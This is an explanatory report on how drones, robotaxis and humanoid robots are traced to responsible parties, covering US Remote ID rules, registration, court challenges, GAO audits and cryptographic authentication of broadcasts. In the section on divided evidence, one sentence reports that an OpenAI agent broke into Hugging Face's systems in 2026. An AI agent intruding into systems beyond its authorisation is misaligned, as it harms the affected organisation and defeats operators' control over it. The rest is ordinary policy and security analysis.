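# Tracing drones, driverless cars and robots to someone answerable: registration, remote identification and import rules

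## What it takes to trace a machine to someone answerable

Attribution means establishing which machine caused harm and which person or company answers for it. This was usually easy with older machines, because a car had a driver inside, a crane had an operator in the cab, and an industrial robot was bolted to the floor of a company's factory. Drones, driverless cars and walking robots can operate with nobody in or beside them, so over the past decade or so governments have introduced registers, radio broadcasts, identity codes and import rules to help link them to someone answerable.

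*Principles of Robotics*, formally published by Boden, Bryson and colleagues in 2016, sets out five rules that a group of British engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists drafted in 2010. The fifth is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group considered two models. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, while at the time nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. They chose the car model because people would want to stop a dangerous robot and the injured might want compensation. They thought a register would give an injured person "a place to start" but would not settle blame, since a designer and a user can share fault for the same accident.

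Attribution comes before liability, the question of who must pay or face punishment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on software agents, uses the term "thin identity" for the tie between an AI's actions and the humans behind it. Without that tie, a court cannot consider whether anyone was negligent, and a regulator cannot run a licensing system.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define embodied AI as AI that is grounded in the physical world and learns through perception and action. It combines the physical body of classical robots, such as factory arms, with the autonomy of software agents. The researchers concede that the label is partly marketing. Many drones fall outside the definition because a person flies them by hand. Police face much the same difficulty tracing these drones, since the pilot may be standing behind a building half a kilometre away.

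### No driver, and several companies

After an ordinary collision, the police start with the driver, who is usually still at the scene with a licence. A driverless taxi has no driver, but people are still involved in its operation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, working from centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo says these agents advise the car and never steer it. Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes, can move a stopped vehicle.

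Other companies give remote staff different amounts of control. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collects answers from seven of them. Tesla said its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey is a critic of the industry, and all seven companies replied that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. It is hard to say who controlled the car, because the software made the move but a person supplied the information behind it. Markey's office did not establish where that worker was, and half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, possibly under foreign law. None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in.

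The companies behind a machine can be hard to separate too. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a vision-language-action model, meaning software that turns camera images and written instructions into movements (Parada, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One Google model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands.

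Suppose the robot had dropped a bracket on someone's foot. Apptronik is the maker, the company that builds the machine. Google DeepMind is the model developer, the company that trained the AI controlling it, and because it is not the maker, its model counts as a third-party model. If Mercedes-Benz directs the robot's work, it is the operator, the person or company that runs the machine at a given time. The owner could be Mercedes-Benz or still Apptronik, since companies often lend machines for trials. Most such projects also involve an importer, which brings a foreign-built machine into a country's market, and an integrator, which joins a robot to its tools, software and safety equipment at a particular site. Either role might fall to one of these three companies or to a fourth.

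Makers and models also don't match one to one. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models into its humanoid, Atlas, beginning with the car industry. One fault in a model could then cause accidents involving robots from two makers, and neither maker's serial numbers would show the common cause.

The evidence needed to trace a machine is split among the companies involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as working out which operator deployed an AI agent from something the agent did. The injured party sees the harm and the company hosting the model has logs tied to an account, but neither can identify the operator alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, each company ran its own investigation, and the source became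 clear only when the two connected. A robot that calls a model over the internet would presumably leave a similarly divided trail, with the maker also holding maintenance data. A robot that runs its model on board might leave the model's developer with no evidence.

### Five links

A machine can be traced to someone answerable only if five conditions hold in order. Someone must notice the machine and read its identifier, a number or code that singles out one machine, one model of machine or one operator. The identifier must be true, a record must link it to a person or company, and an authority must be able to act on that person or company.

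On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen Airport suspended flights after people saw flying objects in its airspace. The next day police said that "a capable operator" appeared to have flown the drones, according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025). Nine months later, with no identifier to trace, the same police force closed the case without suspects and could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been any drones. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, add that the Danish armed forces had concluded from soldiers' reports and technical data that drones flew over military sites several times in September 2025.

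Tracing often ends this way. In September 2026, two flight crews reported a drone near a runway at Reagan National Airport in Washington, and departures stopped for about 20 minutes. ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026) does not establish whether a drone was there. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month.

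A real drone near an American airport should be broadcasting its identity by radio, but someone nearby needs a receiver and has to know how to use it. *Drones* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the US Congress, found that the tribal, state and local police GAO contacted knew little about these broadcasts. GAO warned in a companion article that local forces may lack the technology to receive them. The identification number in the broadcast must also be the drone's own. A false number is arguably worse than none, because it can send officers to the home of someone who had nothing to do with the flight.

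A drone's genuine identification number leads to its owner only if a record links the two and investigators can get that record. The FAA exempts recreational drones of 0.55 pounds or less from registration, and it generally does not make its owner records public. In early 2024, a police officer who had picked up a number had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents nationwide, who typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said this would significantly delay a response. The FAA has since built an electronic look-up system. According to GAO's later notes on the audit, the Department of Homeland Security may use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out.

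The register names a drone's owner, who may have lent it to someone else or may be beyond the reach of the courts. Denmark's prime minister called the 2025 drone incidents hybrid attacks, without directly blaming anyone, and Russia denied involvement. If the operator had turned out to be a foreign agent, having the correct name would probably not have brought anyone before a Danish court.

All five links have to hold, so small weaknesses in each can make the whole chain much less reliable. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chain would hold about six times in ten (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). Real failures are not independent, however. Most of these schemes rely on cooperative identification, which works only if the machine or its user takes part, and a person who switches off a broadcast has probably never registered either. The chain may therefore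 hold for careless hobbyists but fail for the few people the police most want to find.

### Six questions for every scheme

The schemes in use differ in what they were designed to settle, and six questions bring the differences out:

1. Which unit was it?
2. Who owns it?
3. Who controlled it at that moment?
4. Who put it on the market?
5. What software ran it, and whose was it?
6. Whom can an authority compel to answer?

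An easy case from Macau shows that a machine's owner, its operator and whatever controls its movements can all be different, even when nobody is hiding. In March 2026 a 70-year-old woman stopped on a pavement to use her phone and found a humanoid robot standing right behind her. It had been unable to get round her and was waiting. Two officers led it away. The robot was a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree and owned by a local education centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman*. Its operator, a 50-year-old man, told police he had been testing it outdoors. Audacy reported that the robot ran on a mixture of programmed actions and remote human supervision, so control was split between its programming and a person. Police gave it back with a warning. Macau has no law specific to humanoids in public places, but police managed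 without one here because they had the robot and its operator was willing to talk.

Proposals for general rules usually cover only some of the six. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale's fourth rule, which appears in Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws*, would require every robot to indicate its creators, controllers and owners. That covers much of the six, though it is unclear whether a company that supplied only the AI model counts as a creator. A 2020 proposal on the robotics site Robohub would require a licence plate on robots in public spaces, with a database of owners and operators. This would identify the robot and a responsible organisation, but it would not record who was in control at a given minute.

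Software is awkward to identify because it changes. An obvious way to identify it is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots that go on learning after delivery, points out that the first update in the field changes the hash, so it no longer identifies the robot. The paper proposes calculating the hash from things that ought to stay fixed, such as the robot's mandate, the limits of its authority and the keys that authorise updates. The hash then changes only when someone with the right key signs a change to one of these, and each change is recorded. That would keep a robot's identity steady across updates, but investigators would still need a separate log to know which version of the model was running at the time of an accident.

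The person an authority can compel is usually the operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers autonomous systems that have no human operator, or that have outlived any owner investigators can identify. Such cases are rare among machines that need charging, repairs and somewhere to be kept. With robots, the more common problem is that several parties could be answerable, and each has a contract that places responsibility on another.

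### At sale, in use, at the border

Governments have three instruments for settling these questions, and they differ most in when they act.

Registration creates a record, at sale or before first use, that links a machine's identifier to an owner or operator. Each car, for example, carries a vehicle identification number, and a registry ties the car to a keeper. China has begun to give individual humanoid robots their own codes, and The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* finds no equivalent in the United States or Europe. If a resale goes unreported, the record still names the previous owner, and even an accurate record does not show who was controlling the machine at a given time.

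With remote identification, a drone transmits its identity and position as it flies, and some drones also transmit the position of the person flying them. The broadcast form sends this message by short-range radio to anyone nearby with a receiver, while the network form sends it over the internet to a central system. Of the three instruments, remote identification bears most directly on who had control at that moment, but it works only while the drone is transmitting, and a broadcast can't be looked up later unless someone recorded it.

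Import and conformity rules apply at the border or before the first sale. An authority bars certain products or suppliers, or requires a declaration of conformity, a signed statement by the maker or importer that the product meets a rule. These rules can establish who put a machine on the market, and sometimes where its components or software came from and who controls the supplier. Because they mostly cover models rather than individual machines, they can identify a company for an injured person to contact without showing whose robot it was. They also have difficulty covering software, because an update can be downloaded years after the machine has cleared customs.

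## Remote ID for drones in the United States

In the United States, drone owners register with the FAA, and their drones broadcast a number in flight that the FAA can match to the register. The FAA calls this a digital licence plate. The broadcast does not include a name. Unlike a plate, it usually reveals the pilot's location, and it stops when the drone shuts down.

### Who must register and who must transmit

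The duty to transmit follows from the duty to register. Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers anyone who flies a drone that is registered with the FAA or should be. Its operating rules are in *Operating Requirement* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Drones of 0.55 pounds (about 249.5 grams) or less are exempt from registration only when flown for recreation. Anyone who flies under Part 107, the FAA's rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights, must register a drone of any weight, according to Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drone cases. The owner of a 249-gram drone can therefore film a family picnic without registering it, but must register it to film a house for an estate agent.

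To register, an owner gives the FAA a name, contact details and the drone's serial number. The FAA issues a registration number, which goes on the outside of the drone. Recreational fliers register once and use the same number on all their drones, while Part 107 pilots get a separate number for each drone, according to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*. The FAA wanted drones to broadcast an identifier partly because nobody can read a marking on a drone in flight. The drone broadcasts its serial number, which the manufacturer assigns.

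Pilots can comply in three ways. The usual one is to fly a drone with a transmitter built in at the factory, which the FAA calls a standard Remote ID drone. The manufacturer files a declaration of compliance with the FAA, which had accepted more than 300 by June 2024, including those for add-on transmitters. The pilot must keep the drone transmitting from take-off to shutdown, may not disable the equipment, and must land as soon as practicable if the signal stops.

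Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a broadcast module, a small separate transmitter. The pilot must then keep the drone in sight for the whole flight. A recreational flier may move one module between drones on the same account. The broadcast number can then be traced to the owner, but it doesn't show which of the owner's drones was flying.

A drone without a Remote ID transmitter may fly only inside an FAA-recognised identification area, typically a model aircraft club's field. Only recognised community organisations and educational institutions can ask the FAA to approve an area. Both drone and pilot must stay inside the boundary, and the pilot must be able to see the drone, so anyone trying to find the pilot can search the field.

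The rule does not apply to flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure, and the FAA can exempt others, such as research flights and drone light shows. Compliance depends largely on the flier, whereas China has adopted an activation lock that ties flight to registration.

### What the message contains

Built-in Remote ID equipment must be able to send eight message elements, listed in CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation, *Minimum message elements broadcast by standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*. A broadcast module sends seven, listed in the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*.

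| Element | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number, or a session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone's latitude and longitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Latitude and longitude on the ground | Control station | Take-off point |
| Altitude on the ground | Control station | Take-off point |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
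| Emergency status | Yes | No |

Built-in equipment broadcasts the location of the control station, normally the controller in the pilot's hands, so an officer with a receiver can walk up to the pilot while the drone is still flying. A module broadcasts the takeoff location instead, and the pilot may have moved since. Either location can help an officer find the pilot even when the serial number can't be traced to anyone, as with an unregistered drone.

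The message does not identify the person flying. No required element proves that the others are true, so a receiver may not be able to tell a false broadcast from a genuine one. The signal, sent by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, also has a limited range. Estimates run from about one mile, in the 2022 court case described below, to two or three miles, in FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*.

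The session ID in the table would replace the serial number with a code that changes between flights. Under the FAA's first proposal, private service suppliers would have issued these codes so that bystanders could not link an operator's flights, Defense Daily reported. The FAA would still have been able to match each code to a drone. The final rule kept the option but dropped the requirement to connect to those suppliers, which may be why the option has gone unused. In March 2025 the FAA still said operators might be able to choose session IDs "in the future". For now, a drone sends the same serial number on every flight, so anyone who records it twice can tell it was the same drone.

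In the European Union, by contrast, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires a drone with direct remote identification to broadcast its operator's registration number as well as its own serial number. Operators register themselves rather than each drone, and load their number into every drone they fly. Three extra characters, which the operator keeps private, let the drone reject a number that was mistyped or copied from another aircraft. A European officer therefore receives a number registered to a person or company, while an American officer depends on the owner having told the FAA about that particular drone. After a resale, however, a European drone may keep broadcasting the seller's number until the buyer changes it.

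### From a serial number to a name

Anyone with a suitable phone app can read an American drone's serial number, but matching it to a name requires the FAA's register, which the public generally cannot search. Someone whose garden a drone keeps flying over needs the police or the FAA to find the name.

The FAA's authority to share owners' details has widened since the rule came out. Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency may disclose personal records without consent only for certain purposes, which it must publish in advance. The FAA's notice originally covered police requests relevant to the FAA's own enforcement of aviation rules, so a stalking case might not have qualified. According to GAO, a revised notice let the FAA share owners' details from 8 September 2023 with any government agency investigating a possible breach of a law that the agency enforces.

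### The privacy challenge

Congress told the FAA in 2016 to develop a way to identify drones remotely. The FAA's proposal of December 2019 would have required most drones both to broadcast locally and to report over the internet to a service supplier, which would have stored the flight data. The proposal drew about 53,000 comments. Some commenters warned that an internet connection would expose drones to hackers, and the FAA conceded that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties. *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the FAA's final rule of 15 January, kept only the broadcast requirement.

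Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the whole rule. He accepted identification where it served real safety and security needs. He mainly argued that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not allow the government to make every drone pilot transmit a location without a warrant.

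The privacy objection to Remote ID is serious because the Supreme Court has held that tracking can be a search even when the person moves about in public. In one case the government had followed a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days, and in another it had obtained days of location records from a suspect's phone. Remote ID, by contrast, applies to people whom nobody suspects of anything. It also reveals the pilot's location as well as the aircraft's, and the pilot has to pay for the equipment. Tracking was once expensive, which discouraged the police from doing much of it. Brennan called the rule "intrusive tracking of everyone, everywhere, all the time". A pilot flying low behind a garden fence would also be broadcasting a position from home, where the law protects privacy most strongly.

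Judge Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, rejected the challenge for a panel of three. Because Brennan wanted the entire rule gone, he had to show that no application of it could be lawful, and Pillard found that people who fly drones outdoors generally have no reasonable expectation that their location will stay private. Drones fly in the open, like cars on a public road. Three features of the rule also set it apart from the tracking cases:

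- The rule makes owners install a transmitter, but it does not direct the police to monitor anyone. Earlier decisions had treated installing a tracker as only the potential for an invasion of privacy.
- The information is brief and local. The average recreational pilot made seven flights a month, about 94 minutes in total, and nobody could collect the signals from a central point. The FAA had no plans to store them.
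- The broadcast carries no name, and the rule let only the FAA match the serial number to an owner, for purposes of airspace safety and security.

The third reason has weakened. In August 2023, about a year after the decision, the FAA published the broader privacy notice, which allows it to give owners' details to police investigating matters unrelated to aviation. Pillard had noted that the FAA would need to amend its notice, with public comment, before the police could use the register more widely. The second reason also depends partly on police restraint, because a force that put up its own receivers and kept the results could build the kind of flight history that the court found missing. The court declined to rule on such cases in advance, and a pilot who could show actual tracking, or a broadcast that exposed activity at home, could still sue.

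People concerned about privacy also disagree about whether the FAA was right to drop internet reporting and keep local broadcast. Brendan Schulman, a drone lawyer and former head of policy at the Chinese manufacturer DJI, told DroneXL (2022) that internet reporting would have been "very invasive" and that the court's emphasis on local signals vindicated the change. Wing, a drone delivery company with the same parent as Google, takes the opposite view in *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers*. It worries that people could use the broadcast to follow a drone to a customer's house, and argues that a network could show passers-by the drone overhead while reserving its full route for the police. Both dangers are probably real, since a broadcast exposes each flight to anyone nearby and a network creates a searchable record of flights.

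### What the police knew

The FAA required manufacturers to comply with Remote ID rules from September 2022 and pilots from 16 September 2023. It accepted that many pilots would find their deadline difficult or impossible to meet, and held back from routine enforcement until 16 March 2024. GAO audited the scheme from July 2022 to June 2024.

GAO reviewed the FAA's guidance and plans and interviewed officials at several federal agencies and 23 police and drone industry groups. The police forces included New York, Houston, Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. GAO warned that the sample did not represent the whole country. But these large departments have more money and specialist staff than most, so small forces probably knew no more than they did.

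The FAA had given police plenty of advice on operating their own drones but none on using Remote ID to find other people's. Officials at one large metropolitan department had expected direct access to owners' details once pilots had to comply, but they still had to ask one of the FAA's few enforcement agents, with the two-day wait described earlier. The FAA was also opening the register to about 6,000 safety inspectors and technicians to help with inquiries, but it had not told the police about them. Even with their help, police would not have got the owner's name while the drone was still in the air.

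GAO made four recommendations, and by mid-2026 the FAA had met two of them.

The first recommendation was to give local police material on using Remote ID. GAO closed it in 2026 after the FAA supplied slides from a public safety conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, where staff had shown officers an application for looking up drones flying nearby. That is modest evidence for a country with thousands of police forces, because the slides show that the FAA has material to teach but not how many officers have learned it.

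The second recommendation was to plan and deliver an electronic link to the register. The FAA built a look-up system, the Drone Information Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting interface (DiSCVR), which lets authorised users retrieve registrations, compliance records and flight authorisations. GAO closed the recommendation in January 2026. Homeland Security's agencies can use DiSCVR under a formal agreement, but the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, still has no direct access.

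Homeland Security was to build an app that would show officers DiSCVR's results, and GAO's third recommendation was for a plan and timetable. The department first gave April 2025 as its completion date, then August 2025. GAO asked for an update in January 2026, but its latest notes record no reply and still list the recommendation as open. Officers would also need receivers to pick up a drone's number before they could look it up in the app. The department told GAO that the full benefits depended on an extensive network of receivers, and planning for one had barely started in 2024.

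The fourth recommendation, also open, asked the FAA to decide how to provide live, networked data on where drones are. Drone companies told GAO that a short-range broadcast is too patchy for managing traffic. They were reluctant to add a network link because two systems weigh more and may interfere with each other. In 2024 Congress also ordered the FAA to study whether network identification could satisfy the rule. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that its coming regulations on long-distance flights would settle the matter.

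### Fines

A pilot who flies without Remote ID risks a civil penalty of up to $27,500 and the loss of a licence, FLYING reported when the lenient period ended. *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent*, an article in the drone trade publication Autonomy Global, counts 18 documented FAA enforcement actions between 2023 and 2025, with fines from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest fine went to someone who had flown near emergency aircraft at a wildfire. Another operator paid $20,370 after flying over a music festival crowd in Florida and hitting a tree. In each example the article gives, the pilot had done something dangerous in front of witnesses, and the fine was not for a missing broadcast.

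The FAA received 1,860 reports of drone sightings in the year before the article appeared. Comparing that number with the 18 cases gives a sense of how rarely a report ends with a named pilot. The two numbers can't be used to calculate a rate, because many sightings turn out to be nothing and the 18 cases are probably not the FAA's full total.

The FAA has since become stricter. In January 2026 it revised its enforcement order to require legal action whenever a drone endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or is connected with a crime, and penalties can now reach $75,000 per violation. In April it added DETER, a fast settlement programme that gives first-time offenders ten days to accept a reduced penalty in exchange for admitting liability and giving up the right to appeal. Both changes should speed up cases in which the FAA already knows the pilot, but they do little to help it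 identify unknown pilots.

### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, during the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He lost sight of the drone after it had flown at least 2,500 metres towards the fire. It then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft on loan from Quebec with two crew on board, and left a hole of about three inches by six in the left wing. The crew landed safely, and maintenance staff then found the damage and took the aircraft out of service. These details come from the Justice Department's summary of the plea agreement, *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

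The FBI and the Los Angeles police looked for the pilot by canvassing neighbourhoods for surveillance footage, according to DroneDJ's *Ben Affleck questioned as FBI hunts for rogue drone pilot*. At the sentencing hearing, a prosecutor said Akemann admitted the drone was his only after agents searched his home. His lawyer replied that Akemann had not known of the collision and had assumed the drone had lost power or hit a tree. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports both statements. By 31 January, 22 days after the collision, Akemann had agreed to plead guilty.

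Neither the Justice Department's summary nor the report of the hearing explains how investigators found him or mentions Remote ID. The Justice Department credits the FAA with "substantial assistance" without describing it, so a search of the register may have helped. A live broadcast almost certainly didn't help, because it would have given agents the car park's coordinates from the start and they would have had less need to ask residents for footage.

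The drone's weight is the most likely explanation. It was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs 249 grams, according to DroneXL (2025). That is half a gram under the limit, so a recreational owner need not register it or transmit. However, as GAO notes, the exemption covers only drones flown exclusively within the rules for recreational flying, and those rules do not permit a flight out of the pilot's sight into closed airspace. On a literal reading, Akemann lost the exemption by breaking the rules. He would then have had to register and transmit only because his flight was illegal, which does not help an investigator.

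If the drone had been transmitting, its message would have included the controller's position, on top of a car park in Santa Monica. But someone would have needed a receiver within range to record the message during the flight, and mechanics discovered the hole in the aircraft only after it had landed. Remote ID was designed to help an officer find a pilot who is still flying. The FAA keeps no log of broadcasts, and it had removed from the rule the network that would have kept one.

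Investigators have traced pilots without Remote ID in other cases. After a drone struck a Los Angeles police helicopter in 2020, officers found pieces of the drone on the ground, and the FBI identified the pilot from its memory card, DroneXL (2020) reported. In January 2025 a drone held up a National Football League play-off game. State troopers and FBI agents followed it to where it landed and traced the pilot, who had already left, to his home. He admitted that he had never registered the drone, according to the Justice Department. In both cases investigators had wreckage or a landing place to start from.

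The judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and fined him $9,500. He also had to pay $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and for the rent Los Angeles County had paid during the four days the aircraft sat idle. Prosecutors had wanted 30 days in prison. Although the offence was a misdemeanour, the judge thought some time in custody was necessary to deter others.

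### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The American rules are designed for pilots who are close to their drones. Part 107 requires pilots to keep their drones in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight by December 2025. Parcel delivery companies want to fly this way routinely.

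Part 108 is the FAA's planned replacement for case-by-case waivers. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024. The FAA published one on 7 August 2025, which gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. On 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Much of the recent argument has been about whether crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on that question early in 2026.

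The final rule's treatment of networked data will matter more for attribution. A delivery drone's control station may be a company operations room far from the flight, where staff watch several aircraft at once. The station's coordinates would give a police officer under the drone an address to contact, but no operator nearby to approach. To learn which employee or program was directing the drone at the time, the officer would need the company's logs.

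## Checking whether a drone's broadcast is true

A basic Remote ID message gives an officer a serial number and a position, but nothing in it shows whether either is genuine. Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz warn in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* that a sender can make any claim the format allows. An observer can't tell whether the message came from the drone overhead or from another transmitter within range. Their document is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules.

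The weakness comes partly from a deliberate choice to let everyone read the message. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Remote ID and Tracking* (2022), an industry standard usually cited as F3411-22a, defines the message formats, and the FAA accepts a method of compliance that builds on it. ASTM chose Bluetooth and Wi-Fi because phones already receive both, and a phone can read a broadcast without a password or prior connection.

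A false message can hide its sender or incriminate someone else. In *TBRD*, Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone copying a genuine message and rebroadcasting it near a stadium while flying is banned there. The serial number would be real, so the police might investigate an owner whose drone was somewhere else.

A missing message is harder to interpret. The drone may be exempt, its transmitter may have failed, the pilot may have chosen not to transmit, or the receiver may be too far away. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2023) puts the broadcast range at up to about one kilometre, less than the estimates of one to three miles given earlier.

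### Signing the message

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes a single digit of the broadcast position, the check fails. In practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so only the private key's holder can sign.

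ASTM's standard allows but does not require signatures, and it does not specify how to encode them. A receiving app sends the signature to an online verifier, which reports whether the message is valid, so an officer without a phone connection cannot use this check. Veara and colleagues point out that American regulations do not require any authentication.

The IETF's Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) specifies much of what ASTM left open. Card and colleagues describe the overall design in RFC 9434. Anyone can copy a serial number. DRIP replaces it with an identifier calculated from the drone's public key, so someone who copies the identifier still cannot sign messages to match it. The drone's registry signs a statement that it has registered the key, and a higher registry vouches for that registry. The drone broadcasts these statements along with its position. A phone that already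 holds the top registries' public keys can check the whole chain offline.

However, a copied message still carries a valid signature. Card and colleagues therefore want the drone to sign something that changes often, that nobody can predict and that the observer can check independently. The drone's current position suits this well. If the observer sees a drone at the position and time given in the signed message, that drone almost certainly holds the key. Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest that each signed message should expire after about two minutes.

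The identifier, two timestamps and a signature take 88 bytes, but the older version of Bluetooth carries only 25 in each transmission. The drone has to split them across several transmissions, and losing one would normally make the rest unusable. DRIP adds extra data that lets a receiver rebuild one lost piece.

DRIP could also bring into use the session ID, a changing code that the FAA allows in principle but drones do not yet use. A drone could take a new identifier for each flight, with its serial number held in a private registry that the police could consult.

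### Disclosing the key afterwards

Signing a message takes a lot of computation for the small processor in a drone. A message authentication code takes much less. The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and a receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results. On its own, this would be useless for a public broadcast, because anyone who could check the code could also forge one.

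TESLA, a protocol unrelated to the carmaker, solves this with a delay. Suppose a flight will last 600 seconds and the drone needs a new key every second. Before take-off, software picks a random number as the last key, K600. It runs K600 through a hash function to get K599, hashes that to get K598, and continues down to K0. Anyone can calculate K599 from K600, but nobody can do the reverse. The pilot submits K0 to a trusted server. Doing so commits the pilot to the entire chain without revealing any later key.

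In second 5 the drone sends its message with a code calculated from K5, which is still secret. In second 6 it discloses K5. An observer who stored the earlier message can now check its code, then hash K5 five times to see whether the result is K0. A forger can't use K5 by then, because receivers reject any new message that relies on a disclosed key. The delay gives the drone the same advantage over everyone else that a digital signature provides through computationally demanding mathematics. If a message goes missing, the observer can still check all the earlier ones when the next one arrives.

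Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, has used TESLA operationally since July 2025. Galileo has few satellites and their identities rarely change, whereas new drones appear all the time. So TBRD, the system that Veara and colleagues built, has to let observers check drones they didn't know about in advance.

In TBRD, the pilot's phone makes the keys inside its trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off from ordinary apps. The phone sends K0 and the flight details to the server and loads the working keys onto the drone. The server accepts flights only from a phone the pilot has linked to that drone. An observer can collect messages offline and check them with the server later. The server also records when each flight began and ended, so it can detect messages replayed from an old flight. A thief who captures the drone gets only the unused keys for that flight.

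This approach brings back a version of the private service supplier that the FAA dropped from its final rule in 2021. The drone doesn't need a connection in flight, but somebody would have to run the server, and the public would have to trust it. If a flight outlasts its keys, the drone goes back to sending unauthenticated messages.

Veara and colleagues measured how much time and power authentication takes on an ESP32-S3, a type of small circuit board already common in add-on Remote ID modules. They had it authenticate 100 bytes of data once a second. TESLA's code took 10 milliseconds on average, against 1.2 seconds for a digital signature, so with signatures the board could not keep up with the standard's one message a second. The board drew 129 milliwatts for the code and 216 for the signature. Multiplying power by time suggests that the code used about 200 times less energy. TESLA's authentication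 data took up 68 bytes, about half of the signature's 139.

These savings depend on the signature chosen for comparison. Veara and colleagues used a 512-bit key to match the very high security of their code. The IETF design uses a smaller key, and its 64-byte signature is slightly shorter than TBRD's 68 bytes and would presumably be faster to calculate. TBRD could also take less space with shorter codes, since Galileo cuts its own to 40 bits. TESLA probably keeps a large advantage in computation, but it doesn't halve the message overhead compared with every signature.

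The researchers also ran a simulation in which four drones crossed a 40-metre square, using each other's broadcasts to avoid collisions. When the simulation added five false drones, all four real ones changed course. With TBRD in use, the real drones ignored ten false ones and flew their planned routes. The simulation passed messages over a computer network and did not model radio reception.

TESLA's main drawback is that an observer must wait one second to tell whether a message is forged. That delay is acceptable for an officer looking for a pilot, but it may be too long when two drones are about to collide.

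### Comparing signal strength

Authentication ties a message to a key but doesn't check the position it reports. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues note in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) that an aircraft with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. They check the claimed position against the strength of the received signal, because signal strength depends on where the transmitter is and every Remote ID receiver already measures it.

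Signal strength falls fairly regularly with distance. In decibels, the strength at a receiver is P = A − 10·n·log10(d), where d is the distance and n describes how quickly the signal fades (2 in open space). A depends mainly on the drone's transmit power. The standard message doesn't include that power, so a weak signal at a single receiver could come from a distant drone or from a nearby one with a weak transmitter.

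With two similar receivers the unknown A cancels out:

P1 − P2 = 10·n·log10(d2/d1)

Suppose the position in the message is 200 metres from receiver 1 and 400 metres from receiver 2. With a path-loss exponent of n = 2, the signal at receiver 1 should be stronger by 20 × log10(2), or about 6 decibels. If both receivers measure the same strength, the transmitter is probably about equally far from each of them, and the claimed position is suspect.

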